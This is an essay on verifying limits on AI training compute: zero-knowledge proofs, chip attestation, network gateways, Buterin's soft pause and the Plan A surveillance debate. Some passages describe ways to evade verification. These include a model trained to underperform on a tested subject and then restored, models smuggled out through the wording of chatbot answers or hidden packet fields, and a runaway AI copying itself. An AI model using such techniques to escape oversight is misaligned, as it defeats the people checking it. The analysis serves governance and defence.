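Cryptographic proofs of computation work partly because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a developer claims to have multiplied two grids of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, to get a third. Repeating the work the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. An auditor can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, multiply the second grid by it, and multiply the first grid by the result. She then multiplies the third grid by the same random column and checks that the two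 answers match. This takes three million multiplications, and if she picks her numbers from a large enough range, a wrong grid will almost never pass. Zero-knowledge systems use related methods on numbers the developer has committed to, so the auditor never sees the grids. But the developer has to do a lot of extra computing to prepare the proof.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest system for language models. The developer first commits to its finished model. The auditor then chooses some test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Committing first stops the developer from tuning the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights, preparing the proof took 131 seconds, and the auditor could check it in less than half a second. These times cover the main operations, timed separately, and the passages were only 512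 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

Such a proof covers only the finished model, so a model trained with ten times the permitted computing power could pass as easily as one trained within the limit. The method would suit a rule about what models can do, although a developer might train a model to do badly on the tested subject and restore its ability afterwards.

To prove that it kept to a limit on computing power, a developer would have to prove each step of training. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and frontier models are far larger than VGG-11. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. The system trains only a small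 set of weights and takes about 17 seconds to prove each step, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. A laptop can check the proof of the whole run in under a fifth of a second.

Researchers have also built proofs that a committed model gave a particular answer. A developer could use them to show that the model it sells is the one a government tested. An auditor would need to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but she would still not know whether the developer had secretly trained another model.

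### Attestation

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain something like May's tamper-proof box. They support confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and model even while the chip is using them, so the owner of the data centre cannot read them. When the computer starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs a report, called an attestation, with a secret key. A remote customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate before sending any data.

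An inspector could use attestation in the same way. The developer would run a small program, approved by both governments, that counted operations and signed the total. The attestation would show that the approved program was running, and the inspector would see the total but not the model. Baker and colleagues list an unsolved problem. Even if inspectors know what system software a chip has loaded, they need a reliable way to work out what the developer's own code, which may be disguised, is doing.

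Confidential computing now slows AI chips only modestly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with the protection on and off on a server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when running a model and 10 to 13 per cent when training one, mostly because traffic between the chips had to be encrypted. For a developer with 100,000 chips, the training loss would be like switching off at least 10,000 of them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they tested speed, not security. As recently as April, Ansari had described the technology as limited to single chips, so running it across eight is progress. But a frontier training run connects thousands of servers, and the test did not measure traffic between servers.

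Security is the more serious difficulty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, explains that manufacturers made this technology fast partly by giving up resistance to physical attack. The processor's memory encryption always turns the same data into the same scrambled text, and researchers have exploited this by attaching a device to the memory's wiring. Commercial customers can accept the weakness because they rely on the cloud company to guard its building, but under a treaty the building's owner is the one suspected of cheating.

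Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited time and access could defeat a chip's security, but thinks most attacks would leave damage that an inspector could see. A FlexHEG's sealed enclosure would also make tampering visible. Attestation would still depend on the manufacturer. To check an American data centre, Beijing would have to trust an American company's assurance that the signing keys belonged to genuine chips with no hidden features.

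### Watching cables and power

Another approach is to monitor a data centre's traffic without modifying its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that all data entering or leaving the data centre would have to pass through. The gateway would hash the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes. Later, the inspectors could pick a hash and demand the original data. The owner would send it to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the work and check that the declared model gave the same answers.

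Neither side would have to trust the other's equipment. A splitter in an optical fibre divides the light, so each side can receive its own copy of the signal. The owner can check that only correct hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that the hashes match the traffic. Because the owner might hide messages in spare parts of each data packet, the gateway also has to overwrite those parts with random numbers that neither side controls. To produce them, each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them as the police combined the halves of a Clipper key. Neither can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

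The gateway would make it harder to get the results of secret training out, but it would not detect the training itself. The owner could still carry a model out on a disk, so the scheme needs guards at the doors. A developer might also hide a stolen or forbidden model in the wording of its chatbot's answers. In the worst case, at about a tenth of a bit per token, a cluster of 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always gives identical answers to identical requests would prevent most of this leakage. Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

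Power meters are much simpler. A large training run draws high, steady power for weeks, and data centres already meter their electricity. But Ansari points out that climate simulations can show the same pattern, and found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Programs that combine power readings with network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool them in those tests.

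Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a way to check whether chips are idle. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

Inspectors can combine these signals by comparing verified work with each site's total capacity. At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. If verified work makes up 90 per cent of that, the unexplained tenth could reach 10^26 operations in under four months. If it makes up 99 per cent, the remainder would take more than three years. But real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so inspectors would have to know how fast an honestly reported run should go before they could treat a shortfall as suspicious. Baker and colleagues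 also list this as an open problem.

The table compares the methods as they stood in late 2026.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What must be trusted | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed snapshots and re-running | Whether sampled chips' work matches declared runs that kept the limit | Firmware, its signer and a shared cluster | Unmeasured | No secure version yet |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a claim about a committed model or training run is true | The mathematics and the checking program | 17 seconds per step for restricted fine-tuning | Research systems; impractical for frontier training |
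| Attestation | Which software a chip has loaded | The manufacturer, and the chip's physical protection | 1 to 3 per cent when running models, 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight chips | On sale, but weak against the chip's owner |
| Network gateway | Hashes, and whether sampled traffic matches declared work | Guards on the building and the replay facility | A few months' work for a demonstration | Design only |
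| Power monitoring | Roughly how hard a site is working | The meters | Low | In use, but poor at identifying training |

### How long the tools would take

Several reviews since late 2024 have assessed whether governments could verify a treaty with available tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. The main exception among the new devices was one version of FlexHEG, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. They also argued that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

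Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three depend on technology: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying, which would need little preparation. They expect a determined state to be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They think the human methods would work better the more accomplices a government needed and the less loyal those accomplices were, and secretly training a frontier model would need many engineers.

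*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the work, says that some resemble past agreements on sensitive technology and are about as easy to verify. It also says that a method may be reasonable for road traffic figures but impractical for state secrets. Cryptography matters here because model weights are much closer to state secrets than to traffic figures.

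*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include cryptographic proof of training, three include re-running declared work, and seven include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to cope with known data centres because, in the worst case, inspectors can have the power cut off, and confirming that a chip is off is far easier than finding out what it is doing. They think the search for hidden sites will fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, already have no publicly known owner.

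Mechanisms built into chips have the longest lead time, up to eight years by an estimate Ansari cites. By then, China may make enough of its own chips to do without chips that contain these mechanisms. But demand for verification is already growing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has since recommended that national AI institutes develop verification technology together.

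A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, cameras and informers. Cryptography would come later, if at all, and would mainly make verification less intrusive. That could still decide whether governments sign a treaty, because a government may refuse to let rival inspectors near its computers but agree to give them hashes.

### Proofs that a state demands

The cypherpunks valued these tools because they removed the need to trust an intermediary. Chaum's blind signatures let a customer pay without trusting her bank to keep her purchases private. Public-key cryptography did away with the central registry of keys. The network gateway comes closest to that ideal because it lets two hostile governments cooperate without sharing a processor, though it still needs guards, inspectors and a facility for the replays. Every other method in the table except zero-knowledge proofs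 requires one side to trust a manufacturer, a meter or a shared cluster.

With zero-knowledge proofs, no trusted party has to check the claims, but one still has to decide which claims to check. Eric Hughes defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively, and a cypherpunk would choose what to prove and to whom. Under a treaty, governments would write the statements that developers had to prove. Shavit says that refusing to cooperate would indicate guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

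The developer still gains some privacy, because an inspector who receives a proof learns only whether the claim is true, while an ordinary inspector sees all the material being inspected. Ruling out undeclared work reduces privacy more, since governments must know where every large group of chips is. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They would limit it to uses of thousands of chips for months at a time, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Shavit calls it "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" to police people's personal computers in this way.

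Limits on scale would protect individuals, but they would not restrict what governments asked large developers to prove. The auditor in Liang and colleagues' protocol can choose any score, including how often a model refuses certain requests. A government could use the protocol to demand proof that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, but one worried about its critics could also demand proof that a model refuses to discuss a banned book.

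## Vitalik Buterin's proposal for a temporary cut in computing power

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed an emergency measure that would stop nearly all the world's large-scale AI hardware for a year or two, regardless of who owned it. Most proposals for controlling AI chips would instead let some government decide whose chips may run.

Buterin was born in 1994, too late for the 1990s mailing lists, but he shares many of the cypherpunks' values. Ethereum runs smart contracts, the self-executing agreements that Nick Szabo championed. erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* lists the cypherpunk ideal of letting people "verify everything" among his aims, with AI models auditing software so that users don't have to trust whoever wrote it. He also fears that superintelligent AI, if built the wrong way, could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless.

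### Defensive technology and liability

In November 2023 Buterin published an essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted faster technological progress in general. Buterin shared much of his enthusiasm but wanted to speed up the particular technologies that help people protect themselves without handing power to a central authority. He called this d/acc, for "defensive, decentralised, democratic" acceleration.

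In *d/acc*, a sequel to the essay, Buterin (2025) imagined a new virus in 2042. Pocket air testers detect it, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Air filters have already slowed the spread, so this is enough to end the outbreak in two months, apparently without any compulsion. Strong encryption is another technology that favours the defender.

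Buterin distrusts central control even when its purpose is safety, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He suspects that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

Buterin found the reply from the AI safety community most compelling. People there argued that defensive technologies might be enough if superintelligence were 50 years away, but that some people expected it in about six. He therefore asked which regulations he would support if the danger were high and only five years remained.

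Buterin had two doubts about ordinary regulation. The first was that its rules could quickly become outdated. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had trained a very good model for a reported $6 million, counting only the final training run, so the threshold already looked outdated. Second, he thought armies were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own armies from safety rules.

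Buterin's first choice was therefore legal liability, which makes people pay for the damage they cause and does not depend on a technical threshold. He would first hold users liable, because they decide what the AI does. He feared that rules aimed at developers would encourage them to keep their models secret, check customers' identities and shut out whole regions of the world. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He suggested extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, such as a laboratory's DNA synthesiser, to give them a reason to secure it beforehand.

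Liability deters only people who expect to face a court. Buterin concedes that it does not reach armies, and it would hardly deter a developer who believed that a disaster would leave nobody alive to bring a lawsuit. He wrote that he would choose the soft pause if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability.

### Three signatures a week

The aim of the soft pause is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. Buterin mentions that governments could do this by registering hardware and verifying its location, then sets out a more advanced design.

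1. Manufacturers put a trusted component in every industrial-scale AI chip, but not in consumer hardware.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies sign a message allowing the chips to go on running. At least one of the three must have no military ties.
3. The component checks the signatures and stops the chip if any of them is missing.
4. In an emergency, at least one body withholds its signature. The chips start again when all three resume signing.

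With an ordinary renewable licence, the authority can refuse to sign for a particular machine, but Buterin's chips would all accept the same signatures. A signed message allowing chips to run during week 40, for example, would work in all of them, so the signers could not permit a data centre in Texas without permitting one in Shenzhen. They would not need to know who owned the chips, because owners would not have to ask them for permission.

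The three organisations that sign could still cheat by signing in secret and giving the signatures only to their allies' armies. Buterin suggests that the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy and check. Everyone could then use the signatures. He presents the proof as optional, but the design seems to need it to prevent this kind of cheating.

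The all-or-nothing rule addresses his worry about armies, since a law ordering companies to shut down their machines can contain exemptions, and officials can add more later. Buterin also objects that people usually discuss hardware regulation in terms of export controls, which assume that "we trust our side, but not the other side". He criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this approach risks combining the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power, and prefers to limit everyone equally.

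### What the cut would do

A 90 per cent cut would completely stop every chip with the component, rather than slow every cluster to a tenth of its speed. The remaining tenth of computing power would come from consumer devices and chips without the component. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a 90 per cent cut would return the world's computing power to its level about two and a half years earlier, and a 99 per cent cut about five years earlier.

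Buterin argues that such a cut could decide a fast-moving struggle between humans and a runaway AI by depriving the AI of most of the machines it needed to think and copy itself. Less dramatically, it could give people time to prepare after a warning. He expects a year of work in "wartime mode" to achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

Cutting computing power would cause enormous disruption, because industrial AI chips run customer service, programming tools and medical software as well as dangerous experiments. The rule against exempting armies would also prevent exemptions for hospitals, and defenders would lose the AI systems they use to look for security flaws. Buterin says that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm, which is plausible. But the signers might hesitate to make such a disruptive cut until the danger was obvious, and by then it might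 be too late.

### Who would sign, and who would install the component?

Buterin does not name the three international bodies. Since all three must sign, any one could stop the world's AI industry by refusing. This is useful in an emergency, but it also makes it easier to stop the chips by mistake or for leverage. A government that controlled one body could demand concessions every week.

As with other renewable licences, a thief could use stolen keys to keep chips running but not to shut them down. During a pause, the thief would need only the keys of the bodies refusing to sign, perhaps only one body. Owners might also be able to save signatures for later. If the component allowed one week of work for each new signature, an owner could leave some chips idle for a year and use the 52 saved signatures during the pause. To prevent this, each component would need a clock that the owner could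 not tamper with.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem because they don't have the component. Suppose every new industrial chip had it from a certain date and computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Older chips would still provide 40 per cent of total computing power after one year, 10 per cent after two and a half and 1 per cent after five. Owners also retire old chips, which would shorten these times. Even with the shortest development time Ansari cites, 18 months, a programme that began now could not cover 90 per cent of computing power before about the end of 2030. In January 2025 Buterin was considering the possibility of superintelligence by then.

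Coinlive reports that one critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, which he was sure would not happen. Buterin accepted that a pause would be very hard to achieve, but thought it easier than other kinds because governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that wanted to defect during the pause would have to manufacture new chips, which takes months of preparation, instead of secretly flipping some switches.

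This is a good answer only if every country that makes advanced chips takes part. Huawei's output in 2026 is small beside Nvidia's, but if Huawei's chips lacked the component, China would have much of the world's working AI hardware once other chips stopped. Presumably Washington would refuse those terms, and Beijing would refuse to put an American design into Huawei's chips. Both governments have shown reluctance. China summoned Nvidia over an alleged off-switch in the H20, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act avoids requiring one.

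The all-or-nothing rule also doesn't fully prevent military exemptions. Signers could not exempt an army's chips if those chips had the component, but a government could order chips without it. Buterin expects random inspections to catch this. Armies do not usually let foreigners inspect their computers, though, so they might still avoid the shutdown.

If manufacturers could update the component's software, whoever controlled the updates could make it accept separate signatures for separate chips, and then switch off the chips of chosen owners. A rule fixed permanently in the silicon would be safer against this, but nobody could repair a flaw in it.

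Buterin thinks that the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. That seems optimistic, since most phones and laptops are online all day. The pressure to extend it might also be strong, because he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He accepts that liability and the pause are both temporary measures to give defensive technologies time to develop.

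### Sanders and Verdon

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres, partly to give democratic control a chance to catch up. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), Buterin replied on 17 December that it would be more effective to prepare the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent at a critical moment. He also wanted policymakers to distinguish very large clusters from consumer hardware. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2025) presents this as a disagreement with Sanders, but Buterin had also acknowledged that slowing down had benefits. A moratorium limits the growth of computing power but provides no way to shut down existing machines.

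In 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. Verdon, a physicist who uses the pseudonym "Beff Jezos", founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He also runs Extropic, which develops AI hardware, so he would have a commercial reason to dislike a compulsory component.

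Verdon has long argued that civilisations grow by capturing more energy and using it more intelligently, and that those that hold back lose to those that do not. He has also accused people who warn of catastrophe of helping to centralise power, a subject he discusses in his interview on the podcast Manifold. He thinks anyone able to slow AI down would be more dangerous than the AI, and that people are safer if many of them have powerful systems.

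Buterin agrees with some of this. Coinlive reports that in the debate he named two main fears. He feared that powerful AI would fall into the wrong hands and, more strongly, that it would make authoritarian rule permanent, because AI surveillance could remove weaknesses that earlier dictatorships had. He had designed the soft pause so that nobody could use it to favour one side. Verdon could still object that three bodies able to stop most of the world's AI would hold a great deal of power, even if they could use it only on everyone at once.

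Their disagreement about speed is harder to settle. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, would be safer if it took eight years to arrive instead of four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but he doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path. Verdon's argument about competition is strong against one country slowing down alone but weaker against a pause by every competitor, which would be much harder to arrange.

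### Support for a slowdown in 2026

On 8 November 2026 Buterin went further than in his reply to Sanders, saying that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good" (quoted in Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). Five days earlier, voters in 10 American states had decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of which proposed limits or bans. Buterin argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. The delay would therefore be short, and people could use it to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He expected a year's delay in AI to hold science up by much less than a year, since research depends on many other things.

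His point about algorithms also counts against the soft pause. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the gains would offset a 90 per cent cut in about two years, roughly the longest pause he proposed. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Local bans also do not provide the equal treatment he had asked for, since a company that cannot build in one state can build in another, or abroad.

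EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's criticism of what he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories would take the lead and then push for a worldwide halt. He thinks this would spread mistrust even among laboratories that care about safety. He had told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, that if AI speeds up its own progress enough, a small lead will keep widening, and a single breakthrough might let its discoverer overtake everyone else. Instead of Plan C, he favours stronger and more widely held defences, splitting models' weights (presumably so that no single holder could run the model alone) and wider access to models with published weights. Wider access would make a pause less complete, because people could keep running the smaller open models on ordinary computers. That would protect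 them from whoever controlled the pause, but any dangerous models small enough to run this way would also stay in use.

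## The dispute over state power and surveillance among people worried about AI

Vitalik Buterin fears both superintelligent AI and the governments that might control it. Others who take the danger from AI seriously share both fears but disagree about which should matter more in chip policy. The argument intensified on 9 July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, published a proposal called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

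Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox say that *AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040*, the post announcing the new scenario, calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

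### Plan A's rules for chips

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, drafted parts of the plan and explains its logic in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments do not trust each other, so each must be able to see what the other's chips are doing and stop them.

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
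- Data centres register too, and inspectors check that they are very secure against hackers.
- Data centres that train models publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
- Either government can halt the chips at any time, eventually through cryptographic software and until then through cruder switches.

The two countries would also track down existing chips and move them to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent, and calculates that a government hiding the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The 98.5 per cent estimate looks optimistic given Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no publicly known owner, though governments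 could demand sales records that outsiders never see.

Under this system, companies would keep training models up to a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly a decade using those models to work out how to make smarter ones safe.

From 2030 the United States and China would also stop big companies from training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody would try to track down copies of older ones. In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any firm with enough computing power could build comparable ones.

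Under Plan A, if the deal collapsed, each government could destroy the computing power that the other had built since the deal began. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this as each side's chips having kill switches controlled by its rival. The balance depends on each government expecting the other to retaliate. Buterin's design instead uses one set of signatures for every chip in the world, so it cannot single anybody out.

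### The comparison with controlled medicines

Many readers called this an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that American governments already regulate addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies must also prove that they are secure. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people who do not make or sell it never notice the rules. He thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

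His rough guess is that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of annoyance among American industries to about the 95th. He first estimated a move from the 40th to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted estimated the 20th to the 95th. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent, which falling costs would soon offset.

Alexander admits that the medicine rules mean more forms for doctors, missed prescriptions when something goes wrong, and occasional shortages. He also mentions that enforcing the ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning, street searches and Mexican cartels. Whether chip rules would turn out like the rules for Xanax or the ban on cocaine depends on how badly people want to evade them. Smuggled AI chips already sell in China for up to twice the manufacturer's price, so there is some demand for evasion. But chip smugglers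 need industrial customers and large buildings, and the police would have little reason to search people in the street.

His analogy does little to show that rules for factories stay limited to factories, a weakness he doesn't address. Rules for controlled medicines start at the factory, but pharmacists must also record each sale to a named patient in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Plan A has no equivalent record of people who use chatbots.

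Alexander's other defence is that much of what critics fear already exists. The government imposed several comparable checks on chip sales in January 2026, though only on sales to China. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier over violent scenarios. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company had decided against it. Alexander thinks Plan A could give chatbot users more privacy than they have now, because it calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning companies would not keep a record of what people typed.

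### Uranium and general-purpose chips

The strongest dissent from inside the community comes from somebody who helped shape the existing controls. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay that circulated on the forum LessWrong, he writes that he played a leading role in advising the federal government on AI chip exports. He criticizes a wider habit of presenting the choice as one between an enormous risk of extinction and a harmless delay, and does not mention Plan A.

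He argues that a slowdown is harmless only if the means of enforcing it are harmless, and that some people want control over the world's computing power that anyone would call draconian in another context. Whoever ran the controls would be very powerful, because the controls would have to be severe and everyone would need computing power. He fears that such a regime could make authoritarian rule permanent, especially if governments set it up while democracy was already in retreat. He thinks the result could be worse than extinction, since it might include vast suffering, and that this danger is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent.

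Advocates of strict controls often compare chips to uranium, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did in 2025. One critic of the comparison replies that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the mines, enrichment plants and reactors without asking what households do with their electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so checking how people use them means looking at the work of everyone who relies on them.

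Like Shavit, he had once hoped to find a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses and leave the rest private. After searching for many months, he concluded that there was probably none, and he knows of no real precedent in the history of computing. Shavit's scheme of hashed snapshots would keep training largely private, but it works by matching chips to declared training runs, and a data centre that serves customers has no single run to declare.

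Under Plan A, training centres would be transparent, while centres serving customers would, according to 80,000 Hours, stay private. Inspectors would still have to confirm that a private site was not secretly training a model. Unless limits on the links between chips ruled that out, inspectors would have to sample its traffic, which consists of people's conversations and documents.

The essay still accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules. It argues that stricter controls do more harm, so each step needs its own justification. Its author could consistently support licences for shipments to China and oppose a worldwide system of monitored data centres. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* makes a related distinction. The campaign group wants countries to ban superintelligence but rejects bans on data centres, because computing power has many other uses. That spares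 ordinary users, though a government would still need a way to detect companies breaking the superintelligence ban.

### How many people the rules would reach

Plan A would require very few people to register. Someone buying a laptop or a phone would not have to fill in anything, and Alexander notes that a device costing less than $40,000 almost certainly does not contain an H100. He cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could organise in secret.

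The number of people affected is much larger if it includes everyone whose data passes through a monitored building. The AI Futures Project expects AI to do most of the world's office work by the mid-2030s, so a great deal of business, politics and private life would run on the chips in those buildings. One critic found that the plan would guarantee zero data retention on only about 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It would allow a weaker, probabilistic form on up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion could run with neither protection. The critic also objected that the plan had elaborate measures to stop governments from cheating on the chip limits but nothing similar to stop them from dropping the privacy rules.

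A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work if it allowed far more private computing and dropped the ban on open-weight models. This is a large concession, because the computing limits and the ban are the parts that most resemble what the cypherpunks opposed. It suggests that the core of the plan is a limit on training and a way to verify it, which a government could adopt with much less intrusion. The co-author acknowledged that a government could also do the reverse.

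Alexander says that ending open-weight training would be a real loss of freedom, but doubts that it would change much. The best open models of 2026 cost more than $100 million to train, and he does not expect companies to give away ones that cost $10 billion. He also expects governments to restrict open models soon anyway, because nobody can add safeguards to a model that people run themselves. Defenders of open models reply, as campaigners for encryption did, that it matters even if only a few people run models on their own machines. Officials then cannot treat doing so as a sign of guilt, and everybody else can switch to running their own if they start to distrust the companies. Alexander's point about money does not answer this, because it explains why open models may disappear, not why a government should forbid them.

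### Whether the limits would creep downwards

A fixed threshold for identity checks would apply to more customers as computing got cheaper, but officials could prevent this by raising the threshold. The problem is harder for Plan A because the computing power needed to build a particular dangerous model falls over time. Raising the threshold would protect ordinary users but also let someone build that model while staying under the limit.

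Today it would take almost 13,000 H100s running at full speed for three months to perform 10^26 operations. Suppose a model trained with that much computation is dangerous, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed to match it by either one-third or two-thirds each year. The table shows how many H100s could then train a matching model in three months. Both rates are illustrative, and Plan A would try to slow algorithmic progress.

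| Years from now | Computation needed falls by a third a year | Computation needed falls by two-thirds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 3,900 | 480 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 18 |
| 9 | 340 | Fewer than 1 |

Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s. At the slower rate, the job would need fewer chips than that in the first year, and at the faster rate it would fit in a university department within six years. Better chips would reduce the number needed further.

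Alexander acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* that once somebody can train a dangerous AI on academic hardware, rivals that do not trust each other cannot make a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. He writes that entirely stopping the trend toward needing less hardware could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. The plan is to use the pause to make powerful AI safe before then, within a decade or two. If that research took longer, governments would have to choose between giving up the limits and extending them to much smaller machines.

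The plan already includes a first step of that kind. If production of consumer computing hardware seemed on course to reach about twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current rates, governments might tax or cap it until manufacturers redesigned their chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Alexander counts this tax among the plan's real drawbacks. The redesign may be worse. Video games and AI both depend on multiplying grids of numbers, so a chip that does one well can usually do the other at least slowly. A chip that reliably blocked AI training would have to detect what its owner was using it for, which would bring the control into people's homes even if nobody needed a licence to buy a laptop.

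### Who could abuse the switch

Each government could shut down the other's chips, and might do so for reasons unrelated to AI. In a trade dispute, a country that depended less on AI might threaten to shut down the chips of one that depended more. Critics also pointed out that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of a shutdown. One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. A loose arrangement may reduce the risk from AI, but a government would probably want more structure before giving a rival the power to damage its economy.

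Alexander calls the deal "trustless" because neither side could gain by cheating. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disputes this, arguing that both countries would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to spy. The paper adds that monitoring cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or relative power change. The plan also relies on verification technology that Alexander says is one or two years away, though other reviews expect several of the methods to take longer. He recently recommended grants to organisations working on the technology.

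A government could also use the system against its own citizens. If every large data centre needed a licence, officials could refuse one to a company whose owner had criticised them, without needing the switch. Alexander fears a version of this, in which a less idealistic government bans open-weight models but forgets to make companies publish their research. That would leave the restrictions in place without the measures intended to spread power.

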